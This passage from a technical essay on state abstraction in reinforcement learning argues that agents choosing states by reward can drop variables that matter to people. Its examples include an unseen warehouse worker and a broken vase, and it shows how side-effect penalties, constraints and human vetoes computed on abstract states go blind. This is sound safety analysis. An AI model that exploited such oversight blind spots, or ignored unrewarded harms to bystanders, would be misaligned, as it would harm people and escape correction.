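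Majeed's thesis gives a reason to use Q-learning on such states. He proves that Q-learning can converge even if the states do not form an MDP, and that it is necessary and sufficient for this that all the underlying situations grouped into a state have exactly the same Q*. The result covers environments with infinitely many underlying situations, and some whose rules change over time.

### Why the bound does not cover bystanders

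Every quantity in Hutter's proof is an expected sum of rewards, so the theorem places no limit on the agent's losses by any other measure.

Suppose a delivery robot can use the left or the right aisle of a warehouse. The aisles are equally long, the reward counts only deliveries, and running into somebody does not slow the robot down. In one history a worker is in the left aisle, and in another the worker is in the right one. Both actions have the same value in both histories, so the histories fall into the same square. If the robot always takes the left aisle, it hits the worker in one history but loses no reward in either, as the theorem allows. After the collision, the history in which it hurt the worker merges with one in which it hurt nobody, because future deliveries bring the same reward in both.

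A finer grid doesn't prevent the merger, because equal values fall in the same square at any width. The merger therefore differs from an approximation error, which a designer can reduce by allowing more states.

Approximation can hide harm even when the reward reflects it. If two histories differ only in a one-point penalty that arrives 51 steps later, their values differ by 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.0046. This is less than ε = 0.005, so they may share a square. Two histories that differ only in a 0.4% chance of a one-point penalty at the next step may also share a square. Under the theorem, such losses are negligible, which is correct when loss is measured in discounted reward.

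### Open Problem 10 and its resolution

The number of squares grows exponentially with the number of actions, because the grid records a value for each action. Hutter considered a coarser map that records only which action is best and its rounded value. With two actions and the same grid width, this map would need about 4,000 states instead of 4 million. He proved that it works without rounding, but left open whether the loss stays small with rounding (his Open Problem 10).

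The answer is no. Jan Leike soon found a counterexample, according to Majeed and Hutter's *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*. The counterexample appears in *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016), the journal version of Hutter's paper.

A small case with γ = 0 shows how such a map can fail. On a dry floor, a robot earns 0.50 for driving slowly and 0.49 for driving fast. On a wet floor, it earns 0.48 for driving slowly and 0 for driving fast, because it crashes. Driving slowly is best on both floors and the best values differ by only 0.02, so the coarser map may merge the floors. Suppose the robot has driven fast only on dry floors and slowly only on wet ones. In the merged state, driving fast has averaged 0.49 and driving slowly 0.48, so the robot chooses to drive fast and crashes on the next wet floor.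 The crash would be just as bad if the differences of 0.01 and 0.02 were a thousand times smaller, so no bound in terms of ε can hold.

Majeed and Hutter's 2021 paper fixes the map by adding a third item to the state, a list of all nearly optimal actions. Driving fast is on the list for dry floors but not for wet ones, so wet and dry floors get different states. The list creates a margin between acceptable and bad actions that averaging cannot remove. If the rounded values within a state differ by at most ε, the loss is at most (1+3γ)ε/(1−γ)².

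Majeed's thesis, completed a few months earlier, had conjectured a similar result after tests on random MDPs found no counterexample. The paper proves it, apart from an extra factor in the number of states that grows with the number of actions.

The repaired map needs far fewer states than the grid. For γ = 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 1, the bound is 14,800 states with two actions and about 19 million with ten. The paper lowers the ten-action bound by splitting each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Four such decisions are enough to pick one of ten actions, so the bound falls to about 1.2 million states.

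But the repaired map lists only which actions are nearly optimal, while the grid also preserves how bad the others are. With the repaired map, an action that loses half a point and one that loses everything can look alike in the state. This makes no difference to an agent that always follows its best policy, but it could matter a great deal to one that still explores or has to choose another action when its best one is unavailable.

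*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) extends the guarantees to maps that merge actions as well as histories. In a symmetrical room, moving left in one half can count as the same abstract action as moving right in the other. Handing over a parcel and throwing it onto the doorstep could likewise become one abstract action if they had the same value, and the policy would then not determine which of the two the agent does.

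### Older classifications of state abstraction

These maps extend a classification for ordinary MDPs that Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman published in 2006. They distinguished five kinds of exact abstraction, from fine to coarse. States may merge only if they agree on:

- their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each block;
- the action values of every policy;
- the optimal action values;
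- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

Hutter's exact MDP maps belong to the first kind. Extreme aggregation is a rounded version of the third, and the map in Open Problem 10 is a rounded version of the fourth.

Hutter's 2014 paper gives an example in which the last kind fails, again with γ = 0. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in situation 0 and 1 in situation 1, and always leads to situation 0. Action β gives rewards of 0 and 1/2, and leads to either situation with equal probability. So α is better in both situations. But an agent that merges them and always plays α stays in situation 0 and averages 1/6, while one that always plays β averages 1/4. β is therefore optimal in the surrogate MDP built from these averages. This shows that sharing a best action is not enough to make a merger safe, even when reward is the only concern.

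*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds the loss from four kinds of approximate state merging in MDPs. For merging states with similar Q*, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ)², the same as Hutter's. For merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, it is 2ε(1+γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³, where |S| is the number of original states. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.005 and 100 states, the first bound is 1 and the second is 901. No agent can lose more than 10, so the second bound guarantees nothing. Merging by similar predictions therefore gives a weaker guarantee for reward, although it requires the states to be similar in more ways. A designer who cares only about guaranteed reward has good reason to prefer merging by Q*.

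### Value-equivalent models

Value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies a similar idea to models of the environment. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for chosen sets of policies and value functions. They may differ in every other way, including in their predictions of what the agent will see.

The chosen sets determine what such a model must represent. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses a related measure to compare two state-action pairs. For each value function in a set, the measure adds each pair's immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. The distance between the pairs must be at least as large as the largest difference between these sums for any function in the set. If the set includes all functions with values between −1 and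 1, pairs at distance zero must agree on the reward and on the probability of every next state, but if it contains only the optimal value function, they need to agree only on Q*.

In the warehouse, turning towards the worker and turning away have the same reward and lead to equally valuable states, so the distance between them can be zero under the optimal value function alone. Adding a function that is 1 if the worker is hurt and 0 otherwise raises the distance to at least 0.9 when γ = 0.9. A designer can therefore use the set of functions to specify what matters apart from the reward.

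Rosas also lets the abstraction change during learning. He bounds the error in the agent's values by

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1−γ)

The agent starts with coarse states and refines them once its learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because further practice with the coarse states would then gain little. The method limits how many bits the abstract states and actions can carry, as Hutter's scores do differently, but it measures the damage from merging states by its effect on value. The states are coarsest at the start, when the agent also has the least experience of what can go wrong.

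### The criteria compared

The table is ordered roughly from coarse to fine. The pedestrian is the one who passes behind a parked van and has no effect on the reward. The entries for Cost and ICost assume Hutter's basic code, which treats rewards as symbols. The entry for Cost also assumes that a one-state map is available.

| Criterion | Separates histories if they differ in | Light | Hidden pedestrian | Does reward size count? |
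|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* grid | optimal action values | kept | dropped | yes |
| Value-based cost | action values that fit the experienced rewards | kept if the data include mistakes | dropped | yes |
| ICost | long-run patterns of reward | dropped | dropped | no |
| Cost | next states and rewards, if the saving exceeds the bits for the states | dropped | dropped | no |
| Joint code for observations and rewards | next observations and rewards | kept | kept | no |

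The order holds in Hutter's example of two situations that each have a value of 4.74. Their next rewards differ, so separating them can shorten a code for the rewards, but the Q* grid merges them because their values are equal.

Cost and ICost should be finer than the two criteria based on value, but at the light they lose a distinction that both value-based criteria preserve. Cost is also coarser than expected when the coin and the person arrive in one observation. It then selects a single state, while the value-based cost with γ = 0 selects four.

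## Deciding whether a lost distinction changes what the agent does

In the warehouse example, the robot's state did not record which aisle the worker was in, and the robot hit the worker. A good objection to blaming the feature map is that the reward counted only deliveries, so the robot would have had no more incentive to avoid the worker if its state had recorded the worker's position. On this view, the fault lies in the reward, and the way to protect the worker is to correct the reward and leave the abstraction alone.

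### Where the objection is right

If a variable affects neither the rewards nor anything else that affects them, the Bellman equation gives each action the same value whatever the variable is. The same actions are therefore optimal whether or not the agent's state includes the variable. If the left aisle is slightly shorter and shorter trips earn more, a robot that maximises reward takes the left aisle even when its state records that the worker is standing there.

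A result by Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, helps to divide the blame. (They later replaced this report with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).) They compare two scores for the same history of actions and observations. One comes from the agent's own utility function, usually its discounted reward. The other comes from the designers' utility function, which is about the state of the world and so has to be averaged over all the states that the history leaves open. Misalignment is the average gap between the two scores, and Everitt and Hutter prove that

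value to the designers ≥ performance by the agent's own measure − misalignment

Their agents plan from the whole history and have no feature map, but the inequality holds for any policy, including one that depends only on abstract states. A map that drops something the reward depends on, such as the light over the two buttons, lowers the agent's performance as measured by its own reward. A reward that ignores the worker adds to the misalignment. So if the left aisle is shorter, the objection is correct.

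It is less convincing as advice. Everitt and Hutter give four reasons why a programmed reward is unlikely to match what its designers want: they don't fully know their own preferences, they can't code all of them, the reward function depends only on the agent's actions and observations, and the agent's actions may affect the reward in unintended ways. Designers who expect to get the reward wrong have to care about what the agent can still do once they discover the mistake.

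If nothing the agent can observe ever reflects a variable, no refinement of the feature map will recover it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy studies agents whose reward depends on things they do not directly perceive. In one example, there are two hypotheses about which state is rewarding. The best policy differs between them, but the agent cannot find out by experiment which hypothesis is true.

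### Ties between equally rewarded actions

If the two aisles are again exactly equal, a robot that sees the worker can always take the empty aisle and earn as much reward as any other robot. A robot whose state omits the worker cannot follow that policy. If the worker is in each aisle half the time, this robot collides with the worker on half its trips, whether it always goes left, always goes right or flips a coin.

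Seeing the worker doesn't protect anyone by itself, because the first robot could also break ties by a coin flip, or even take the occupied aisle every time, without losing any reward. But someone can give it a further instruction that settles the tie, and that instruction would be useless to the other robot, which can't see the worker.

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes one form of this instruction. The agent ranks its assigned task above reducing side effects. A number called the slack limits how much expected task reward it may give up to reduce them. With no slack, side effects influence the agent's choice only when options tie exactly on expected task reward, which is rare outside toy examples.

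Suppose the left aisle earns 1 point per delivery and the right aisle 0.98, and the worker is equally likely to be in either. A robot that always takes the empty aisle averages 0.99, so it can avoid every collision if its slack, the reward it may give up, is 0.01 per delivery. A robot that can't see the worker collides on half its trips on average, however much slack it has, unless it stops delivering. Saisubramanian and her coauthors warn that their method does not suit safety-critical side effects because it puts the task first, so it is a better fit for minor harms such as scuffed floors than for collisions with people.

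If the agent selected its map using only the first objective, the map may not contain what the second objective refers to. This is true even if the second objective is just a part of the reward that the designers forgot, as a defender of the objection could fairly reply. That reply therefore doesn't justify leaving the abstraction alone.

### Checks computed on abstract states

Designers who distrust a reward often add a separate safeguard, and many safeguards work from the agent's state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a general form of penalty that is subtracted from the reward. The penalty is a factor β times the current state's deviation from a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If an intact vase and a broken one share an abstract state, breaking the vase causes no deviation, so the penalty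 is zero however large β is.

Constraints have the same problem. In the constrained MDP used in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, a cost function labels each state 0 or 1, and the agent must keep the expected total cost below a limit. Suppose one abstract state covers 1,000 recorded situations, ten of them dangerous. A label of 0 would miss all ten, while a label of 1 would count the 990 harmless situations as violations.

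The second error can stop an agent from making progress. In that paper, the agent that stayed near the start had learned uniformly low values. Its states were still separate, but it had failed to learn which ones were risky. The reading that helped it was just the distance to the nearest water cell.

More elaborate safeguards also depend on the agent's state representation. Attainable-utility methods penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other objectives, and a related method rewards it for staying able to perform future tasks. Suppose a future task is to put flowers in a vase. If the agent's model treats the intact and the broken vase as one state, it predicts the same success in both cases, so for this task neither method gives the agent a reason to protect the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that these methods assume a sufficient state representation, and that penalties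 and constraints "rely heavily on the fidelity of agent's state representation". They add that the representation may include only what the task requires, which is what Hutter's criterion aims for.

In some methods, the agent asks a person which features of the environment it may change, but it can't ask about a feature that its state lacks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that criteria of this kind require a set of state features, which puts a greater burden on the reward designer. When the agent selects its own states, nobody has made sure that they include those features.

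A human supervisor who approves plans written in terms of abstract states cannot tell where the worker is, and neither can the robot. If the supervisor watches the camera feed instead, they can stop the robot in time, but the robot cannot learn when to expect a veto. If the supervisor vetoes the left aisle whenever the worker is in it, the robot learns only that people veto the left aisle half the time.

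More feedback only improves the robot's estimate of that half. Everitt and Hutter describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a module that learns the reward from human feedback has too few parameters to approximate it well, however much data it gets. A module that reads abstract states can likewise learn only rewards that are constant within each block. In such cases it may be easier to change the warehouse than the robot, for instance by closing the aisle while someone is working there.

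### When a stand-in stops working

The objection depends on the reward ignoring the variable, but sometimes the reward already accounts for it. The cleaning robot that used closed curtains as a stand-in for a sleeping person lost points for waking people. If it wakes someone napping with the curtains open, the mistake comes from the state-abstraction map, and the designers have nothing to correct in the reward.

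Saisubramanian and colleagues collect real incidents of this kind. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. Treating all hair on the floor as dust causes no such mistake in a home where nobody sleeps there. In Boston, seagulls standing in the road stopped self-driving cars that were programmed to avoid obstacles. The goal was good, but the cars' programming didn't account for the fact that a bird will move if a car edges forward, until the developers added this later.

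None of these machines selected its states by code length, but they support Saisubramanian and colleagues' claim that a side effect doesn't always mean the system has the wrong objective.

The agent's own behaviour can also hide a difference. Xin Li (2025), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, describes two situations that have the same outcome if the agent waits but different outcomes if it acts. An agent that always waits has no evidence that the two are equivalent. A robot that has never put anything on either of two shelves might merge them, although one is about to collapse. The merger is harmless until the robot's job changes to stacking shelves.

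In the opposite case, the reward stops depending on the variable. In the earlier example, shards from a broken vase slowed the robot's wheels and made its deliveries late. If somebody fits larger wheels, breaking the vase no longer affects the reward. A robot with the vase in its state would keep protecting it for a while, because breakages lowered its reward in the past, but would unlearn this as new rewards came in. Here the objection holds, and keeping the vase in the state only delays the point at which the robot stops protecting it.

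### Correcting the reward later

Suppose people do notice the problem and correct the reward. The result depends on what the agent still has on record.

Li distinguishes merging states for the purpose of acting from erasing the record of how they differed. Suppose U and V are independent coin flips and the present task needs only U. An agent can merge the four combinations into two states and act on those. If it also stores V in a one-bit buffer that its actions ignore, it can split the states again when V becomes relevant. An agent that erased V would behave identically until then, but couldn't split them again. Li proves that erasing information can remove possible repairs but never add any, provided that the agent's later observations are the same either way.

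Hutter's agent meets this condition because it keeps its entire history, but doing so takes a lot of storage. Daswani lists the need to store an uncompressed history as one of two major problems remaining in feature reinforcement learning, so anyone building a practical version will be tempted to delete some of it.

How much a lost distinction matters depends on whether the agent can recover it by observing the environment again. Kosoy defines a class of rewards that depend only on the environment's present state, as judged by its observable consequences, and proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began. Other rewards also depend on past events. An agent can estimate these only while it remembers its whole history, and after forgetting, it may never be able to estimate them again.

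If a robot loses track of whether a vase is broken, it can go back and look. It may not be able to recover the distinction between an original painting and a copy. Suppose the robot saw somebody swap the original for a copy that no test available to it can tell apart from the original. If the robot deletes its record of the swap, later correcting the reward to favour genuine paintings won't help, because the robot can no longer tell whether the painting is genuine.

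Li also works out when it is worth keeping information that has no present use. In one example, storage carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, and a repair worth 2 becomes possible at the third step. Keeping the information until then yields 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A rule that compares each step's storage penalty with that step's benefit deletes the information immediately and gains nothing. But if the repair comes after more than ten steps, the total storage penalty exceeds the value of the repair, even if the repair is certain to come. Neither Cost nor ICost has a term for these future penalties and benefits, since both are computed only from past data.

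#### How long reselection takes

An agent that stores its history can recover a lost distinction, but not quickly. Suppose a delivery robot has earned 1 point on each of its first 10,000 steps. A person is in the corridor half the time and arrives or leaves with probability 0.01 per step. The robot's state map ignores the person. The designers then add a detector that is right 89% of the time, and the robot gets 0 instead of 1 whenever the detector reports the person.

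To a map that ignores the person, the new rewards look like fair coin flips and take 1 bit each. A map that records the person needs 0.5 bits. Recording the person takes 0.081 bits at every step, old and new, and at the old steps it saves nothing. The old steps therefore count against the variable by about 810 bits, and each new step makes up 0.5 − 0.081 = 0.419 bits of this. Cost cannot favour recording the person until after

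810 / 0.419 ≈ 1,930 further steps

This number of steps is a minimum. The calculation uses long-run averages and assumes that the robot's behaviour stays the same and that the search proposes the variable as soon as adding it shortens the total code. It also ignores the bits needed to encode the new map's extra frequencies. If there are 100 of these at about five bits each, they add about 1,200 steps.

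It also assumes that the agent codes the rewards from before and after the correction separately. Hutter's formula puts them in the same lists, where 10,000 old points dilute the evidence from the new ones and roughly double the delay in this example.

| Score and treatment of the old steps | Further steps needed |
|---|---|
| Cost, old and new rewards coded separately | 1,930 |
| Cost, old and new rewards in the same lists | 3,930 |
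| Value-based cost with γ = 0, old and new rewards together | 980 |
| Cost, old rewards recalculated under the corrected reward | 0 |

The figure for the value-based cost assumes one action and a penalty of ½ log n for the extra table entry. This cost does not include a code length for the states, so the old steps do not build up a deficit, but they still dilute the evidence.

Under Cost, the delay in restoring the variable is proportional to the number of steps the agent took before the correction, and is at least 19% of that number. A robot that had taken a million steps would need at least 193,000 more, and the person would be in the corridor for half of them. If the person instead came and went at random at every step, recording whether they were there would take one bit per step and save only half a bit, so Cost would never restore the variable.

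The last row of the table shows a remedy, which is to apply the corrected reward function to old experience as well as new. This is possible with the reward functions that Everitt and Hutter consider, because they take the whole sequence of actions and observations as input. The 10,000 old steps would then immediately favour the variable by about 4,190 bits. Hutter's agent receives its rewards as plain numbers, so somebody would have to rewrite them in its history. They could do this only if the stored observations reveal whatever the new reward depends on.

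An agent that has discarded its history cannot recover the variable's past values. It can start collecting data again if the variable is still visible, as the person in the corridor is, but not if the only evidence was a swap it saw once.

The correction can also work without restoring the distinction. Suppose driving slowly earns 0.6 points per step whether or not the person is there. After the correction, driving fast earns 0.5 on average, so the robot with merged states slows down everywhere. The person is now safe from fast driving, but the robot no longer receives the penalties, which were its evidence that the person matters, so it may never learn to speed up in an empty corridor.

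### Whether other goals need the same information

These delays would matter less if most goals called for the same distinctions, because a map selected for one reward would then usually still work after that reward was replaced. *Natural Abstraction*, a mathematical essay on LessWrong, examines this idea in a very simple setting. An agent sees a situation, encodes it as one of a few possible messages, and chooses an action from the message alone. The problem is to decide which situations should share a message.

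Without further assumptions, we can't rule out any way of grouping the situations, because each is the best one for some goal, namely a goal that rewards the agent for naming the right group. Even for a single goal, the best grouping into three groups and the best grouping into four can have no information in common, so an agent that is allowed more groups may do best by reorganising its states entirely instead of refining them.

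The essay also draws on David Blackwell's theorem that one grouping is at least as good as another for every possible goal only if it preserves every distinction the other makes. It follows that only the map that merges nothing is safe against every possible correction of the reward.

If goals may depend only on certain features of the situation, a map that keeps those features works for every permitted goal. But someone has to know in advance which features those are.

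Having many goals also helps an agent keep distinctions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The paper also gives algorithms that extract this model from the agent's policy. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly shows that adding policies or value functions can shrink the set of value-equivalent models.

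As a rough illustration, suppose each goal depends on a given variable with probability 0.3, independently of the other goals. The chance that the variable is protected is then 30% with one goal and 97% with ten. Hutter's agent has only one reward, so it corresponds to the 30% case. The independence assumption is optimistic, because even a hundred delivery tasks may not include one that depends on the worker.

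Agents might still converge in practice because they learn from the same world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another LessWrong essay, accepts that learners often arrive at similar concepts under similar pressures, but calls this convergence "contingent and fragile". Its main example is image classifiers, which classify ordinary photographs of apples as people do but can label one a toaster after a barely visible change to its pixels. Agreement on everyday cases is therefore weak evidence that an agent's states contain a distinction that people rely on in unusual cases.

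### Questions to ask about a distinction

1. Does anything the agent observes reflect the variable? If not, no feature map can record it.
2. Does the best action under the present reward depend on the variable? If so, dropping it costs reward as well as safety, and the reward is not to blame.
3. Are there equally good or nearly equally good actions that treat the variable differently? If so, an agent that records it can be told which to prefer.
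4. Do the penalties, constraints and human checks use raw observations or the agent's abstract states?
5. If another variable stands in for this one, when would the two come apart, and has the agent ever been in that situation?
6. If the reward were corrected tomorrow, could the agent recover the variable from its history or by looking again, and how much harm could it do in the meantime?

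## What experiments with self-chosen states show

Researchers have used card games, mazes, a version of Pac-Man and a simulated epidemic to test agents that choose their own states. These experiments are good evidence about distinctions that help an agent earn reward, but much weaker evidence about distinctions that only people care about, because the experimenters judged the agents mainly by reward.

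### Context trees on four small tasks

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the method in practice in 2011. After 5,000 random actions, their agent selected a context tree for each of four tasks. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, gaining 10 points if it finds gold and losing 100 if it finds a tiger. It can listen for the tiger first, losing one point each time and getting the right answer 85% of the time. In Cheese Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze of eleven cells but sees only which sides of its cell have walls, so some cells look alike. The other two tasks were a 4 × 4 grid with uninformative observations and Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

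The agent selected 39 states for Tiger, 43 for the maze, 34 for the grid and 89 for poker. The important part of the maze tree, which Nguyen and colleagues show, separates the six possible observations. It splits two ambiguous ones further by the previous action and sometimes by the observation before that, so the mouse can tell which of the similar cells it is in. The tree captures only a few of the maze's infinitely many longer-range patterns.

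Nguyen and colleagues measured success by the average reward over 5,000 actions, averaged over ten runs. Their agent did better overall than two older methods, U-tree and Active-LZ, and about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines the predictions of all context trees up to a chosen depth. Their agent finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. They also see an advantage in their agent's focus on rewards, since MC-AIXI-CTW models everything it observes. Two agents can therefore earn the same reward even if one tracks much more than the other, so a reward curve cannot show what information an agent has discarded.

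Comparing agents with each other can also hide a shared mistake. In Tiger, three of the four agents ended up with the same policy: listen twice, open the indicated door if the answers agree, and otherwise listen once more and follow the majority. This policy isn't optimal under the payoffs that Nguyen and colleagues state, although they call it optimal. After a 2–1 split the majority is right 85% of the time, so opening the door loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5), while listening again loses only one. An agent that kept listening until one side led by two would earn about 1.08 points per step instead of 0.33. It would need to know the current lead, which can depend on every answer since the last door opened, and a tree of fixed depth cannot always include that many answers.

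The number of states also depends on the class of maps the agent chooses from, not only on the task. In their 2013 tests of the value-based cost, Daswani and colleagues found that seven states were enough for Tiger, whether the agent selected them by value or by Hutter's original score. For the maze, the value-based agent needed only 16 at best. The trees from 2011 branched on actions as well as observations, and one split could force several others, so they contained many distinctions that the reward did not require and that a more compact class of maps can lose.

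### A sign at the start of a corridor

Ordinary context trees are poorly suited to long-term memory. *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) lets branches of the tree loop back on themselves, so the agent can skip any number of irrelevant observations when it looks back.

The main test was T-Maze, in which a sign at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether to turn left or right at the far end. The correct turn earns 4 points. An ordinary tree has to trace the whole corridor back to the sign, which takes about 150 states for a 50-square corridor. A tree that loops over the corridor squares can do it with six states, however long the corridor is.

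With ordinary trees, the agent failed in corridors longer than five squares. At length 50 it kept a four-state tree, the smallest the search allowed, which recorded only the latest observation and so did not retain the sign. With looping trees, nearly all runs found the optimal policy at every length up to 100, and six out of ten did at 160. Recurrent Policy Gradients, which gives a neural network a memory, had failed in three runs at length 100 and needed about two million steps, compared with 50,000 for the looping trees.

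In a second task, the agent had to fetch a key before it could leave a room. About half of the runs with looping trees came close to the best policy. Agents with ordinary trees learned only to avoid the walls.

Loops could therefore help the kitchen robot remember at noon that it detected gas at eight in the morning. But the consistency theorems do not cover maps with unbounded memory, and the 2012 paper gives no theoretical guarantee of its own.

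In the failed T-Maze runs, the agent had reached the reward at most twice, which was too few times to rule out a bad map. A map that predicts rewards badly adds few bits to the code when there are hardly any rewards to predict. The bad map then leads to a policy that rarely reaches the critical event, so evidence against the map accumulates very slowly. An agent that missed the reward early in a run had little chance of finding it later. Daswani describes the same problem in very large environments, where the agent has to explore systematically to find a good representation but needs a good representation to explore systematically.

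### Pocman and the deleted history

Pocman is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. Each observation has 16 bits, which indicate nearby walls, food and ghosts, the smell of food, and whether a power pill is active. That makes 65,536 possible observations, too many for a context tree that branches on whole observations.

Daswani and colleagues let their value-based agent pick individual bits from the last four observations. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, which they limited to two past observations because the larger version ran out of memory. The two agents earned similar rewards over 350,000 steps. The value-based agent used 0.4 gigabytes of memory and took 17.5 hours on one processor core, while MC-AIXI-CTW used 14.5 gigabytes and took 49.5 hours on eight cores. Hutter and two colleagues wrote in the 2014 review that the value-based agent had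 outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW, but the original comparison is based on a single run.

The 2013 paper shows the selected features for Tiger, where the agent kept only the last two observations. It does not list the bits selected in Pocman, so we can't tell whether the agent dropped any bits that indicate ghosts. The agent loses 50 points when a ghost catches it, so it had a reason to keep them.

To save time and memory in Pocman, the researchers kept only the last 100,000 steps of the agent's experience. This matters for safety because the agent could no longer use earlier experience to restore a distinction it had lost.

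Daswani and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty on large maps. They made it 75 times as strong for Tiger as for Cheese Maze, and thought the right value depended on how random the environment was. A map learned under the weaker penalty could represent a hazard with only a small effect on reward, while one learned under the stronger penalty could leave it out.

Finally, reward sometimes dropped suddenly when the agent switched to a new map, because it did not always know how to act in the new states. Restoring a missing distinction can therefore make an agent behave worse for a while, which would matter if it were working among people.

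### Choosing among 1,489 features

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) contains the most detailed record of what a selection kept and dropped. It adapts Hutter's criterion to choose among yes-or-no features of the history, such as whether a certain observation made up more than half of the last ten.

They first give a counterexample to the original Cost, an environment in which the observation switches between two values on one step in ten and one switch in ten brings a reward. A map that records whether a switch has just occurred needs 0.52 bits per step, while a map with a single state needs 0.08, so the single-state map has the lower Cost even though it records nothing. They then remove the state code, which leaves the code for the rewards and the penalty for complicated maps. Like the weighted score from 2011, this change would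 lead to a map that keeps the light in the two-button example but not the person in the room.

Scoring every combination of features was not feasible, so they first reduced the list:

1. For each possible reward, the method checks in which combinations of features and action the odds of that reward exceed a threshold.
2. It deletes every feature that never changes the answer.
3. It repeats this for many small random sets of features and keeps the ones that survive often enough.

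The threshold accounts for how common each reward is, because ordinary selection methods tend to ignore features that predict rare but important rewards. This helps with rare accidents that carry a penalty. But Yang-Zhao and colleagues used 500 random sets of eight features, so each of the 1,489 features appears fewer than three times per round on average. About 7% never appear in a given round, and the method drops them without testing them.

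The main task was to control an epidemic among 1,133 people, whose contacts came from a real email network. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a group or quarantine a group. It lost points for every positive test and for every person it vaccinated or quarantined, and earned a bonus for ending the epidemic. For comparison, the researchers also chose features with a random forest, a standard statistical method.

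| What the features describe | Candidates | Kept by the new method (four experiments) | Kept by the random forest (two experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate according to tests | 55 | 3–10 | 10–16 |
| Change in that rate | 80 | 4–9 | 0 |
| How often the agent took each action | 693 | 9–17 | 6–12 |
| Exact sequence of recent actions | 633 | 2–5 | 0 |
| Trend in the reward | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Estimated true infection rate | 20 | 0 | 0 |

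The agent learned to end the epidemic early when it used the features from the new method and positive tests carried a heavy penalty. Its reward did not improve at all with the features from the random forest. Yang-Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because the random forest kept the trend in the reward but dropped the change in the infection rate. Both methods were meant to select features that predict reward, but they kept different ones, so the agents behaved very differently.

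The 20 features in the last row of the table estimate how many people are infected, including those nobody has tested. Of the variables in these experiments, this is the closest to one that people care about for its own sake. Neither method kept any of the 20 features. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates, which came from a technique that works badly with so many people, so the result doesn't clearly show that the reward was the cause. But even good estimates might still have been dropped in favor of the test results, because the agent lost points for positive tests, not for infections.

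In an experiment with a strong vaccine, a missing distinction visibly affected the agent's behavior. The agent did not learn that vaccinating somebody more than twice achieves nothing. The candidate features could not isolate this fact, and the selected ones mostly described the current infection rate. If vaccinating had worked well in a state, the agent would vaccinate whenever that state recurred, no matter how often it had already done so. This mistake reduced the agent's reward, which gave the researchers a way to notice it.

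### Why removing distractors also removes hazards

Yang-Zhao and colleagues also tested their agent on four simpler tasks, including one in which a bank has to decide when to stop a suspected robber. For several of these tasks, the 1,000 candidate features included deliberately useless ones, such as whether a random bit was 1. The agent did as well as or better than two rival methods, which tended to split their states for spurious reasons. Ignoring random bits counts as a success here because it leaves the agent with fewer states to learn about.

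But the deletion rule does not depend on what a feature means. Suppose the method considers two features, whether the infection rate is high and whether a nurse is in the room, and asks when a penalty is likely. The answers are:

| Infection rate | No nurse | Nurse in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Low | no | no |
| High | yes | yes |

The two columns are identical, so the method deletes the nurse feature, just as it would delete a random bit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given order of the features, the reduced rule contains only features that affect the answer. This guarantees that the method removes an unrewarded hazard from any set in which it has measured the odds correctly.

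Another example is a version of T-Maze in which the corridor shows one of two observations at random on each square, and the agent has to skip over both to remember the sign. Daswani and colleagues present this ability to forget irrelevant details as the main benefit of looping trees. Suppose that one observation means an empty square and the other means that somebody is lying on the floor. The rewards are unchanged, so the same tree is optimal. When the agent reaches the junction, its state records the sign but not whether it passed anyone.

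The new selection method kept between two and five of the 633 features that recorded exact sequences of actions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues considered these features an arbitrary choice that probably provided little useful information. The proportion kept, 0.3% to 0.8%, gives a rough idea of how likely an unrewarded feature is to stay in the state by chance.

None of the four experimental papers tested whether a variable that mattered to people but not to the reward stayed in the agent's state. The hazards they included, such as the tiger, the ghosts and the robber, all carried penalties. Yang-Zhao and colleagues plotted the infection rate alongside the reward, but the two are closely linked. A direct test could easily be added to T-Maze by putting a person in the corridor, leaving the rewards unchanged, and checking whether the agent's state at the junction differs between runs with and without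 the person.

### Fewer states and larger tasks

Recent work gives designers another reason to want few states. Mustakim and Lehnert studied when a policy learned on small versions of a task also works on large ones. In their game of hot and cold, training starts within three steps of the goal and testing starts farther away. The agent's state consists of its last few actions and observations. They computed the policy by enumerating the possible histories, so it was not limited by a lack of training data. In the larger versions, the agent chose many more bad actions when it remembered one or two steps than when it remembered four.

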